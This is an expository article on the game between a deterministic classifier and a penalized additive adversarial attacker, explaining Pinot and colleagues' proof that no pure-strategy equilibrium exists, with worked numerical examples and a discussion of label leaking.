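# Why deterministic classifiers and additive attacks can lack a pure-strategy equilibrium

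## The game between a classifier and an attacker who perturbs its inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, for example "spam" or "not spam" to an email. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. The attacker benefits from the errors that the classifier's owner wants to avoid, so researchers often model the two as players in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A basic question is whether such a game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no equilibrium exists when neither player randomizes and the attacker incurs even a small penalty for each change. Pal and Vidal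 (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found an equilibrium in a different game, with a fixed classifier whose boundary is locally flat. The results are compatible because the players have different strategies and payoffs in the two games.

### Error rates with and without an attacker

In the game of Pinot and colleagues an input is a point $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions (for an image, the list of its pixel values), and its true label $y$ is either −1 or +1. Inputs and labels follow a probability distribution that both players know. Write $\mu_y$ for the distribution of the inputs whose true label is $y$. The defender, the player who picks the classifier, chooses a function $h$ that sends every point to −1 or +1. This function has to be the sign of some continuous function $g$, so the decision boundary lies where $g$ equals zero. The error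 rate of $h$, also known as its risk, is the probability of a wrong label on a random input $X$ with label $Y$:

$$R(h) = \Pr[\,h(X) \neq Y\,].$$

Without an attacker, the defender's best choice is the Bayes classifier, which assigns each point its more probable label. If 70% of the inputs around some point have the label +1, the Bayes classifier outputs +1 and is wrong for the remaining 30%.

An attacker adds a perturbation $t$ to the input $x$. The result $x + t$ is an adversarial example if $h(x+t) \neq y$ and the norm $\|t\|$ is at most some budget $\varepsilon$. The budget approximates the requirement that a person should not notice the change, which is much harder to define mathematically. The two common norms are the Euclidean length of $t$ and the largest change to any single coordinate. For CIFAR, a family of data sets of small colour photographs, Pinot and colleagues give typical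 budgets of 0.031 per coordinate, which is about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and 0.4 to 0.8 in Euclidean length. Their proofs use the Euclidean norm.

The attacker's strategy is an attack map, a pair of functions $\phi = (\phi_{-1}, \phi_{+1})$. For each input $x$ with true label $y$, $\phi_y(x)$ is the point to which the attacker moves it, at most $\varepsilon$ away. Because the map can depend on the true label, the attacker can move two inputs that start at the same point but have different labels in opposite directions. The defender cannot use the true label, since the classifier $h$ receives only the perturbed input.

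An attack map turns the distribution $\mu_y$ into a new one, the push-forward, with the symbol $\phi_y \# \mu_y$. For any region $B$ of the input space,

$$(\phi_y \# \mu_y)(B) = \mu_y\big(\{x : \phi_y(x) \in B\}\big).$$

In words, the share of label-$y$ inputs that lie in $B$ after the attack is the share that started at points which the map sends into $B$. The adversarial risk is then the classifier's error rate on the moved inputs:

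$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h, \phi) = \Pr[\,h(\phi_Y(X)) \neq Y\,].$$

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares several other definitions of adversarial risk from the literature. The usual one takes the worst point within the budget for each input separately and averages the resulting losses, without using an attack map. Other versions let the attacker move an input at random or perturb the distribution as a whole. Pydi and Jog give conditions under which these versions agree. They also point out that under such definitions the adversarial risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, so even the Bayes classifier will usually make errors under attack that it would not make otherwise.

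### What the attacker pays

In the standard version of the game, attacks are free. The defender looks for the classifier with the lowest error rate under the worst perturbations within the budget, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this problem as the starting point for numerous training methods. Pinot and colleagues object that an attacker who pays nothing has no reason to hold back, even where an attack cannot work or the classifier is already wrong. For a self-driving car, such an attacker would alter every image that the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore subtract a penalty $\Omega$, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and obtain the attacker's score:

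$$S(h, \phi) = R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h, \phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi).$$

The attacker tries to maximize this score and the defender tries to minimize it. Pinot and colleagues study two penalties. The mass penalty charges for the share of inputs that the attacker moves at all, and the norm penalty for the average distance:

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{mass}}(\phi) = \Pr[\,\phi_Y(X) \neq X\,], \qquad \Omega_{\mathrm{norm}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|X - \phi_Y(X)\|.$$

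The general motivation for penalties is that an attacker has limited computing resources and wants to avoid detection. The mass penalty is meant to model a limit on how many queries the attacker can send to the classifier. It does so only loosely, because it counts altered inputs and omits any queries used to find a good alteration (in this game the attacker knows the classifier and needs none). The norm penalty increases with the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack uses the same kind of term.

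Suppose four equally likely inputs lie on a line. The inputs −3 and −0.5 have the label −1, and 0.4 and 2 have the label +1. The classifier predicts the sign of $x$, so it makes no errors without an attack. The budget is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the attacker moves −0.5 to 0.1 and 0.4 to −0.2, each by 0.6, the adversarial risk rises to 1/2. With the mass penalty, which is also 1/2, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40. With the norm penalty, which is (0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3, the score is 0.44. If the attacker also moves −3 to −2, the classifier makes no further errors, and the scores fall to 0.35 and 0.39. With $\lambda = 0$, both plans would score 0.5 and the attacker would have no reason to prefer either.

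Counting the attacker's penalty as a gain for the defender does not affect the question of equilibrium. The penalty depends only on the attack map, so for any fixed map, the classifier with the lowest score is also the one with the lowest adversarial risk. Counting the penalty this way does matter when the defender must commit first, because a classifier can then lower the score by increasing the penalty for successful attacks as well as by making attacks fail.

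### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response to a classifier $h$ is an attack map that maximizes $S(h, \cdot)$, and the defender's best response to an attack map $\phi$ is a classifier that minimizes $S(\cdot, \phi)$. A pure equilibrium is a pair $(h, \phi)$ of deterministic strategies, each a best response to the other.

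Some very simple games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses one if they do not. Even's payoffs are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

In each of the four cells, the loser would have won by turning the coin over, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the players can choose at random and care about average payoffs, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each shows heads with probability 1/2. The average payoff is then zero, and neither player can improve on it because heads and tails each win half the time against a fair toss.

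Games between real attacks and defences may or may not have a pure equilibrium. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports measured payoffs for a zero-sum game in which each side chooses between a defended and an undefended model. On CIFAR10, the game had a pure equilibrium in which both sides used a defended model, and accuracy under attack was 70.53%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the only equilibrium found was mixed, with the defender using the undefended model 21.53% of the time.

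### Who moves first

An equilibrium treats the players as if they moved at the same time. Two related problems have them move in order. In the min-max problem the defender commits to a classifier, the attacker sees it, and the attacker replies with the best attack on it. In the max-min problem the attacker commits to an attack map without knowing the classifier, and the defender replies. The player who moves second has more information and cannot do worse for it, so

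$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{h}\, S(h,\phi) \;\le\; \min_{h}\,\max_{\phi}\, S(h,\phi).$$

Strictly, the formula needs suprema and infima, since a maximum or minimum may not exist. In matching pennies the gap is as wide as possible, because Even gets −1 when moving first and +1 when moving second (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001, *Zero Sum Games*). The min-max order is often the realistic one for a deployed classifier. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argue in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a simultaneous model is safe to rely on only if the attacker learns nothing about the classifier before acting, and that an attacker who can probe the classifier violates this condition.

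A pair $(h^*, \phi^*)$ is a pure equilibrium, or saddle point, exactly when the max-min and min-max values are equal, $h^*$ attains the min-max and $\phi^*$ attains the max-min. Osborne and Rubinstein give the proof. Suppose the pair is an equilibrium with score $v$. No attack scores more than $v$ against $h^*$, so the min-max value is at most $v$. No classifier holds $\phi^*$ below $v$, so the max-min value is at least $v$. Since max-min never exceeds min-max, both equal $v$. Conversely, suppose both values equal $v$ and the two strategies attain them. Then $h^*$ guarantees a score of at most $v$ and $\phi^*$ guarantees at least $v$, so together they produce exactly $v$, and neither player can gain by switching.

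The requirement that both values are attained matters when the players have infinitely many strategies because, as the lecture notes *Two player zero sum games* remark, an infinite collection need not have a largest or smallest member. For example, a player who has to name the largest number below 1 has no best choice. If the two values agree but one player can only get close to that shared value, the game still has an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small stated amount by switching.

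A classifier that attains the min-max is worst-case optimal, meaning that its score under the best attack on it is as low as possible. Such a classifier can exist even when the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, both choices are worst-case optimal because each guarantees a payoff of at least −1 and neither guarantees more.

### Why the standard theorems do not settle the question

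Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium (Daskalakis, *The Minimax Theorem*, 2017). Nash's theorem, as stated in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), gives the same result for every game with finite sets of actions. Neither theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium, and neither applies here, because there are infinitely many classifiers and attack maps.

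Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) allows infinite strategy sets. It proves that max-min equals min-max if each player's strategies form a compact convex set (roughly, a set without gaps or missing limit points) and the payoff is suitably curved and semicontinuous. Semicontinuity means that when a sequence of one player's strategies converges, the limit may be suddenly better for that player than the strategies leading up to it, but not suddenly worse.

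Sion also showed that this last condition is essential. In his example, both players pick a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimizer picks 0 and the maximizer picks a number below 1/2, or if the minimizer picks 1 and the maximizer picks 1/2 or above. Otherwise it is 1. Whichever player moves second can always get the payoff they want, 0 for the minimizer or 1 for the maximizer. Every other condition of the theorem holds, and semicontinuity fails only where the maximizer picks 1/2 and the minimizer picks 1.

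The classification error has jumps of this kind. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, count a point exactly on the decision boundary as an error, so the error can jump up at a limit but not down. This suits the attacker, who maximizes the error, but not the defender, who minimizes it. A sequence of classifiers can label a point correctly by an ever smaller margin and converge to a classifier that puts the point on the boundary, where it counts as an error. Convexity is also a problem, since the average of two classifiers that disagree at a point is 0 there, which is not a label.

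The theorems therefore don't settle whether an equilibrium exists. Pal and Vidal's game also has infinitely many strategies and a discontinuous payoff, yet it has an equilibrium. Proving that Pinot and colleagues' game has none requires a direct argument about each player's best responses.

### Earlier games

Game models of classification are older than the interest in adversarial images. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) traces them to *Adversarial Classification* (2004), in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied spam filtering. In their model, each feature the spammer changes has a cost, and the spammer changes an email only if getting past the filter is worth more than the total cost. They stated that an equilibrium always exists when each possible change costs either one unit or infinitely much, but they left the general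 case open and computed a single move by each player. Brückner and Scheffer had the filter move first and made the sender's cost depend on the squared distance between the old and the new email. With Kanzow, they also studied simultaneous play in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio studied attack detection more broadly, including intrusions into computer systems. Their attacker weighs the reward of an attack against the cost of detection, and their defender weighs detection against false alarms. A mixed equilibrium was certain to exist because there were finitely many possible attacks and classifiers, and they found that the defender has to randomize among a small set of threshold rules. Pinot and colleagues dropped the restriction to finite sets, allowing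 the defender any continuous decision function and the attacker any measurable map within the budget.

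## How an attacker who pays for each perturbation responds to a fixed classifier

Suppose the defender has chosen a classifier $h$, the sign of a continuous function $g$, and the attacker knows it. The attacker then looks for the attack map with the highest score. Pinot and colleagues solve this problem for both penalties and find that the attacker moves exactly the correctly classified inputs that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cause an error. The choice of penalty affects only where the attacker moves them.

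### From a whole attack map to single inputs

The solution depends on the classifier's output where $g$ is exactly zero. That output is 0, which is neither label, so a point on the boundary counts as an error for both classes. An input with label $y$ that ends up at $z$ is therefore misclassified exactly when $y\,g(z) \le 0$.

If the attacker moves an input with label $y$ from $x$ to $z$, that input contributes

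$$u_y(x,z) = \mathbb{1}\{y\,g(z) \le 0\} - \lambda\, c(x,z)$$

to the score. The first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The cost $c(x,z)$ is the distance $\|x-z\|$ under the norm penalty. Under the mass penalty it is 1 for any move and 0 for staying put. With $\nu_y$ for the probability of label $y$, the attacker's score is

$$S(h,\phi) = \nu_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu_1}\big[u_1(X,\phi_1(X))\big] + \nu_{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu_{-1}}\big[u_{-1}(X,\phi_{-1}(X))\big].$$

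The map $\phi_1$ appears only in the first term and $\phi_{-1}$ only in the second, so the attacker can choose them separately. The two problems are symmetric, so solving the one for label +1 is enough.

This problem again splits into a separate choice for each point $x$. The budget limits each move separately, and the penalty is a fixed amount per move or per unit of distance, so moving one input never limits how far another can move or increases its penalty. (With a cap on the total share of moved inputs, the attacker would have to choose which inputs to move.) For each $x$, the attacker can therefore pick a $z$ within distance $\varepsilon$ that maximizes $u_1(x,z)$.

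The separate choices must together form a measurable function, or the adversarial risk might not be defined. Pinot and colleagues leave this step implicit. For unpenalized attacks, Meunier and colleagues obtain a suitable map from a standard selection theorem, and Pydi and Jog prove that some measurable map attains the highest possible risk. Both results apply to general losses that never jump down at a limit. The error minus either penalty meets this condition, so the same kind of argument works here.

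### Which inputs the attacker moves

An input $x$ with label +1 that the classifier already misclassifies contributes 1 if the attacker doesn't move it, which is the most any input can contribute. Either penalty would subtract from that if the attacker moved $x$, so the attacker leaves it where it is.

Suppose the classifier gets $x$ right and every point within the budget is also on the +1 side. No allowed move causes an error, so every move contributes a negative amount. Staying contributes 0, so the attacker leaves this input alone too.

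The inputs that remain form the attackable strip $P_h(\varepsilon)$. Here $g(x)$ is positive, but there is some point $z$ within the budget where $g(z) \le 0$. Moving the input to such a point contributes $1-\lambda$ under the mass penalty, which is positive because $\lambda$ is below 1. Under the norm penalty it contributes $1-\lambda\|x-z\|$. This is positive as well, because Pinot and colleagues also assume a budget of at most 1, so that $\lambda\varepsilon$ is below 1. The attacker therefore moves every input in the strip. (A best response could treat a set of inputs with total probability zero differently, since such a set does not affect the score.)

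With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.5, inputs with label +1 contribute the following amounts:

| Position of the input | Left alone | Moved, mass penalty | Moved, norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | 1 | at most 0.5 | less than 1 |
| Correct, 0.3 from the boundary | 0 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.85 |
| Correct, 0.8 from the boundary | 0 | −0.5 | less than 0 |

The penalty therefore does not protect a fixed classifier. A penalized attacker still causes an error on every input where an unpenalized attacker could. The penalty only deters perturbations that would not create a new error, and the attacker chooses the same inputs to perturb whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.99.

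For the norm penalty, this depends on the assumption about $\lambda\varepsilon$. If the product were above 1, the attacker would not move inputs farther than $1/\lambda$ from the boundary. For a fixed $\lambda$, whether the product exceeds 1 depends on the unit of distance. A Euclidean budget of 0.8 on images with pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes 204 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 255. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on the new scale, the attacker would move only inputs within 2 units of the boundary, or less than 0.01 on the original scale, so the region under attack would be much narrower but would not disappear.

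A cutoff of this kind is standard in strategic classification, the study of people who change their own features to get a better decision, for example on a loan. In the model in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025), a positive decision is worth 1 to each person, and changing one's features costs $c$ per unit of distance. People who can get a positive decision for less than 1 move to the nearest point that secures it, and everyone else reports their true features. There is no separate budget, so the distance $1/c$ plays the role of $\varepsilon$. The main difference is that all of these people want the same label, whether or not they deserve it, whereas the attacker in Pinot and colleagues' game pushes each class towards the other's side.

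### Where the moved inputs land

Under the mass penalty, all successful moves incur the same penalty. So by Lemma 1 of Pinot and colleagues, a best response need only send each +1 input in the strip to some point outside the +1 region, within the budget, and leave all other +1 inputs in place. Usually, infinitely many maps do this. Under the norm penalty, shorter moves incur a smaller penalty, and by Lemma 2 a best response sends each input $x$ in the strip to $\pi(x)$, the nearest point of the boundary.

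A classifier on the plane labels each point by the sign of $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, and the attacker starts with a +1 input at $(0.3,\, 0.15)$, where $g = 1.5$. Because $g$ is linear, the distance to the boundary is the value of $g$ divided by the length of its coefficient vector, which is $1.5/5 = 0.3$. The nearest boundary point is $(0.12,\, -0.09)$. With $\lambda$ and the budget both equal to 0.5, moving the input there contributes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ under the mass penalty and $1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85$ under the norm penalty, while leaving it alone contributes 0. If the attacker moves it further in the same direction, to $(0.06,\, -0.17)$, the total distance is 0.4. The contribution is still 0.5 under the mass penalty but falls to 0.80 under the norm penalty.

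The proof of Lemma 2 has to show that a nearest point exists. Because $g$ is continuous, the points where $g \le 0$ form a closed set. Those within the budget of $x$ form a closed and bounded set, and in a finite-dimensional space such a set has a point nearest to $x$. This point must lie on the boundary, because if $g$ were negative there, it would be zero at a closer point on the straight line back to $x$.

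An input may have more than one nearest boundary point, as Pinot and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier on the line outputs +1 only between −0.3 and 0.3, its two boundary points are equally close to the input 0, and the attacker can use either. When distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate, ties are common even for a straight boundary. For example, the points of the vertical axis nearest to $(0.3,\, 0)$ form the segment from $(0,\, -0.3)$ to $(0,\, 0.3)$. Lemma 2 is stated for distances that come from a scalar product, such as the Euclidean distance, while Lemma 1 holds for any norm. Ties do not change the score, because the attacker's penalty is the same for every nearest point.

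### Why a boundary point counts as an error for both classes

Suppose the classifier output +1 on the boundary instead of 0. The attacker would then have to move the +1 input of the last example strictly past the boundary. Stopping 0.01 beyond it contributes $1 - 0.5 \times 0.31 = 0.845$, and stopping 0.001 beyond it contributes 0.8495. By stopping closer to the boundary, the attacker can bring the contribution as close to 0.85 as it likes but can never reach it, so it would have no best response.

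If the attacker has no best response to a classifier, no pure equilibrium can include that classifier. This is a rather uninteresting way for an equilibrium to fail, because the attacker can still get arbitrarily close to the best possible payoff, and the pair of strategies could still be an approximate equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues count the boundary as an error for both classes, which gives the attacker a best response to every classifier. If there is still no equilibrium, there must be another cause.

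Under the mass penalty, the convention for boundary points hardly matters. All points beyond the boundary are equally good for the attacker, so the attacker needs to move an input onto the boundary itself only when the input is exactly $\varepsilon$ from it.

For a real attacker, finding the nearest boundary point is harder than stopping in the right place. Pinot and colleagues note that finding it may be computationally hard when the boundary is very irregular or the space has many dimensions. An attacker would then settle for a point in a small ball around the boundary, which is often a best response under the mass penalty as well. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) describes the same difficulty in strategic classification. With a linear classifier and a squared Euclidean cost, a formula gives the exact best response, but for non-linear classifiers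 the problem is intractable in general. Geary and colleagues approximate the answer by searching for the lowest-cost point that gets the desired label and clears the boundary by a small margin, subject to an upper limit on the cost. If the search ends at a point that exceeds the limit or fails to change the label, their method returns the original input, just as Pinot and colleagues' attacker leaves an out-of-reach input unchanged.

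### The attacker's best score

Adding up the contributions gives a formula for the score of a best response. Misclassified inputs contribute 1 each, and together they make up the ordinary error rate $R(h)$. Inputs out of reach contribute nothing. With $N_h(\varepsilon)$ for the strip on the −1 side, the best score under the norm penalty is

$$\max_\phi S(h,\phi) = R(h) + \nu_1\!\int_{P_h(\varepsilon)}\!\big(1-\lambda\|x-\pi(x)\|\big)\,d\mu_1(x) + \nu_{-1}\!\int_{N_h(\varepsilon)}\!\big(1-\lambda\|x-\pi(x)\|\big)\,d\mu_{-1}(x).$$

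Each integral is the share of that class in its strip, with a discount for the distance that each input has to travel. Under the mass penalty the discount is the same everywhere, and the formula becomes

$$\max_\phi S(h,\phi) = R(h) + (1-\lambda)\big[\nu_1\,\mu_1(P_h(\varepsilon)) + \nu_{-1}\,\mu_{-1}(N_h(\varepsilon))\big].$$

In the earlier example with four inputs on a line and $\lambda = 0.2$, the strips contain −0.5 and 0.4, half of all inputs. Moving each by 0.6 is a best response under the mass penalty, because it achieves the formula's value of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. Under the norm penalty, moving both inputs exactly to 0 instead raises the attacker's score from 0.44 to $(0.90 + 0.92)/4 = 0.455$.

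The attacker's score is the error rate minus the penalty. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong without an attack, and another 10% lie in the strips, spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.5. Under attack, the error rate is 15% with either penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the attacker's score under the mass penalty is $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.10$. Under the norm penalty, the average distance is 0.25, so the score is $0.05 + 0.875 \times 0.10 = 0.1375$.

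At $\lambda = 0$ both formulas reduce to the usual adversarial risk, which is the error rate plus the share of inputs in the strips. Pydi and Jog prove this in another form, showing that the largest probability with which an attacker can push inputs into a region is the probability of that region enlarged by $\varepsilon$ on all sides. Pinot and colleagues define the strip by the distance to points with output −1, although an attacked input may stop on the boundary, where the output is 0. For an ordinary boundary, this choice affects only inputs at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog show that the points at exactly a given distance from a region have zero volume, so the choice doesn't affect the risk when the inputs have a probability density.

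### What the attack leaves in the strip

After a best response, the strip on the +1 side contains no inputs with label +1. The attacker has moved out all those that started there, and none have come in, because all other +1 inputs have stayed where they were. The −1 inputs in the strip have also stayed, since the classifier was getting them wrong already. Under the mass penalty more −1 inputs may have joined them from across the boundary, while under the norm penalty the new arrivals stop at the boundary itself. In symbols,

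$$(\phi_1\#\mu_1)\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\phi_{-1}\#\mu_{-1})\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big) \;\ge\; \mu_{-1}\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big).$$

If +1 inputs in this strip made up 8% of all inputs before the attack and −1 inputs in it made up 1%, then after the attack the strip contains no +1 inputs, and its −1 inputs make up at least 1% of all inputs. The classifier still labels every point in the strip +1.

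## How the classifier's reply rules out an equilibrium

If the defender keeps the output +1 on this strip after a best attack, every input there is misclassified. Changing the output would correct these errors without causing new ones. Pinot and colleagues turn this observation into a proof in two steps. Their Lemma 3 gives a condition that every best response by the defender must meet, and their Theorem 1 proves that no classifier meets it against the best attack on itself.

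### A condition on the defender's best response

Take any attack map $\phi$, good or bad. For a region $B$ of the input space, write

$$q_y(B) = \nu_y\,(\phi_y\#\mu_y)(B)$$

for the probability that a random input has the label $y$ and lies in $B$ after the attack. Let $P_h$ be the region where the classifier $h$ outputs +1. According to Lemma 3, if $h$ is a best response to $\phi$, then

$$q_1(B) \;\ge\; q_{-1}(B) \qquad \text{for every region } B \subset P_h,$$

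and the same holds with the labels exchanged where $h$ outputs −1. In words, a best-responding classifier gives each region the label that is more probable there after the attack.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $h$ is a best response, but some region $C$ inside $P_h$ contains more −1 inputs than +1 inputs after the attack. Let $h'$ be the classifier that outputs −1 on $C$ and agrees with $h$ everywhere else. On $C$, $h$ gets all the −1 inputs wrong and $h'$ gets all the +1 inputs wrong. The two classifiers make the same errors outside $C$, and the attack map has not changed, so the penalty is the same too. Therefore

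$$S(h,\phi) - S(h',\phi) = q_{-1}(C) - q_1(C) > 0.$$

The defender wants a low score, and $h'$ scores lower than $h$, so $h$ was not a best response. For example, if +1 inputs in $C$ make up 2% of all inputs and −1 inputs in $C$ make up 5%, flipping the output on $C$ replaces errors on 5% of all inputs with errors on 2%.

The inequality in the lemma has to be weak, because if both labels are equally probable in a region, flipping the output gains nothing, so either output is compatible with a best response. The paper's main text has the weak inequality, but its supplement has a strict one, which the argument does not support.

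The published proof also skips a detail. The defender can only use the sign of a continuous function, and $h'$ may not have this form if $C$ has an irregular shape. A slightly smaller flip avoids this. The defender can choose a closed and bounded set $K$ inside $C$ that contains nearly all of the −1 inputs in $C$, and an open set $U$ around $K$ that stays within $P_h$ and contains hardly any inputs outside $K$. There is a continuous function $u$ that is 1 on $K$, 0 outside $U$ and between 0 and 1 elsewhere. If $h$ is the sign of $g$, then $(1-u)\,g - u$ equals −1 on $K$ and $g$ outside $U$, and it is continuous, so its sign is a permitted classifier. This classifier may make new errors in the thin layer between $K$ and the edge of $U$, but the defender can choose $K$ and $U$ so that the loss from these errors is smaller than the gain from the flip.

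When the attacked inputs of both classes have probability densities, the lemma means that $h$ is the Bayes classifier for the attacked inputs. Pinot and colleagues use the more general condition because densities may not exist. Under the norm penalty, for instance, the attacker moves every input in a strip onto the decision boundary, which has zero volume.

### The proof that no pair is stable

By Theorem 1, the game has no pure equilibrium if $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the attacker is subject to either the mass penalty or the norm penalty.

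Let $h$ be any classifier and $\phi$ any best attack on it. After the attack, the strip $P_h(\varepsilon)$ contains no +1 inputs, so $q_1(P_h(\varepsilon)) = 0$, and it still contains all the −1 inputs that started there. Pinot and colleagues assume that every ball in the input space, however small, contains inputs of both labels with positive probability. A strip that is not empty always contains such a ball, so

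$$q_{-1}\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big) \;\ge\; \nu_{-1}\,\mu_{-1}\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big) \;>\; 0 \;=\; q_1\big(P_h(\varepsilon)\big).$$

The strip lies inside $P_h$, where $h$ outputs +1, and yet −1 is the more probable label there. This violates the condition in Lemma 3, so $h$ is not a best response to $\phi$. If only the strip on the other side is non-empty, the same argument works with the labels exchanged. (A classifier that gives every input the same label has no strip at all and needs separate treatment.)

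Pinot and colleagues write the first relation as an equality, which is correct for the norm penalty but not always for the mass penalty. The inequality is enough for the proof.

Since $h$ was arbitrary, no pair of strategies can be an equilibrium. The attacker can gain by switching attacks unless the current one is already the best against the classifier, in which case the defender can gain by switching classifiers.

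A classifier and an attack are not in equilibrium if another classifier does better against that attack. This holds even if the defender has no best response, and regardless of what the attacker would do next.

### A worked example

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the attacks with drawings of two bell curves, and the calculation can also be done with numbers. Let inputs with the label +1 follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs with the label −1 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The two labels are equally likely. The defender classifies each input $x$ by its sign. This rule is the Bayes classifier because the +1 curve is higher exactly where $x$ is positive. The budget and $\lambda$ are both 0.5, and the attacker is subject to the mass penalty.

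Without an attack, the classifier gets a +1 input wrong if the input falls below 0, which is one standard deviation below the mean of the +1 class. This happens with probability 0.159, and by symmetry the −1 inputs have the same error rate.

The attacker can cause new errors on the +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 and the −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0, which make up 0.150 of their respective classes. One best attack moves these +1 inputs 0.5 to the left and these −1 inputs 0.5 to the right. The error rate rises to 0.159 + 0.150 = 0.309. After the penalty of 0.5 × 0.150 = 0.075, the attacker's score is 0.234.

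After the attack, all inputs between 0 and 0.5 are −1 inputs. Those that were already there make up 0.046 of all inputs, and those the attacker moved there make up another 0.075. The defender misclassifies all of them, 0.121 of all inputs, and makes the same share of errors between −0.5 and 0. Flipping the output on both intervals removes all of these errors. The new classifier outputs +1 between −0.5 and 0 and above 0.5, and −1 elsewhere. It is the sign of the continuous function $x(x^2 - 0.25)$, so the rules of the game allow it.

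The classifier's error rate against the same attack falls from 0.309 to 0.067. The remaining errors are the +1 inputs below −0.5 and the −1 inputs above 0.5. No other classifier does better against this attack, because this one makes no errors inside the strips and still predicts the more probable label outside them. The penalty of 0.075 still applies, so the attacker's score drops to −0.008. The attacker would have scored 0.217 against the flipped classifier by leaving all inputs unchanged.

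With the norm penalty, the attacker would instead move all of these inputs exactly to 0, where both labels would be equally common, so the defender could get at most half of them right. The flipped classifier outputs 0 at that point and gets none of them right, for an error rate of 0.217. Shifting its middle boundary from 0 to 0.01 puts all of these inputs on the +1 side and lowers the error rate to about 0.143. Smaller shifts bring it closer to 0.142, but no permitted classifier reaches that value, because a continuous function that is positive at 0 is also positive slightly to the right, where only −1 inputs remain. The defender therefore has no best response to this attack. The original classifier has an error rate of 0.309, so the defender can still do much better by switching, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

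### Why the error falls below its level without an attack

An error rate of 0.067 is less than half the 0.159 that the Bayes classifier achieves on unperturbed inputs. It seems odd that an attack could help the defender do better than the best possible classifier.

This is because the attack map depends on the true label. Before the attack, the curves give an input at 0.3 a probability of 0.35 of having the label −1, so even the better output, +1, is wrong 35% of the time. After the attack, an input at 0.3 must have the label −1, since a +1 input would have moved to the left. A defender who knows the attack map can therefore read the label from the position. Near the boundary, the attack has moved each class to the wrong side, so the original classifier gets every input between −0.5 and 0.5 wrong, and reversing its outputs there makes them all right.

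This also helps with inputs that the attacker did not move. The +1 inputs between −0.5 and 0 were misclassified before the attack, but they become easy to classify because the attacker has moved away the −1 inputs that surrounded them.

An attack that ignores the label cannot have this effect. If the attacker moves all inputs at $x$ to the same point $\phi(x)$, whatever their label, then applying a classifier $h$ to the moved input is the same as applying the rule $h(\phi(x))$ to the original one. That rule is itself a classifier on unperturbed inputs, so it cannot have a lower error rate than the Bayes classifier. In the example, the defender's error rate is at least 0.159 under every attack of this kind.

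### Label leaking in trained networks

Neural networks can pick up the same kind of information during training, an effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an ImageNet classifier on a mix of ordinary images and images attacked with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. This attack computes once how the classifier's loss on the true label depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of ordinary images, but 88.7% of images whose pixels the attack had changed by 8 brightness steps.

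When Kurakin and colleagues replaced the true label in the attack with the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 77.3% without an attack and at most 73.4% with one. Their explanation is that a one-step attack changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, and the network learns to recognize the change. They also found no leaking with attacks that take many small steps, presumably because the resulting changes are more varied and harder to recognize.

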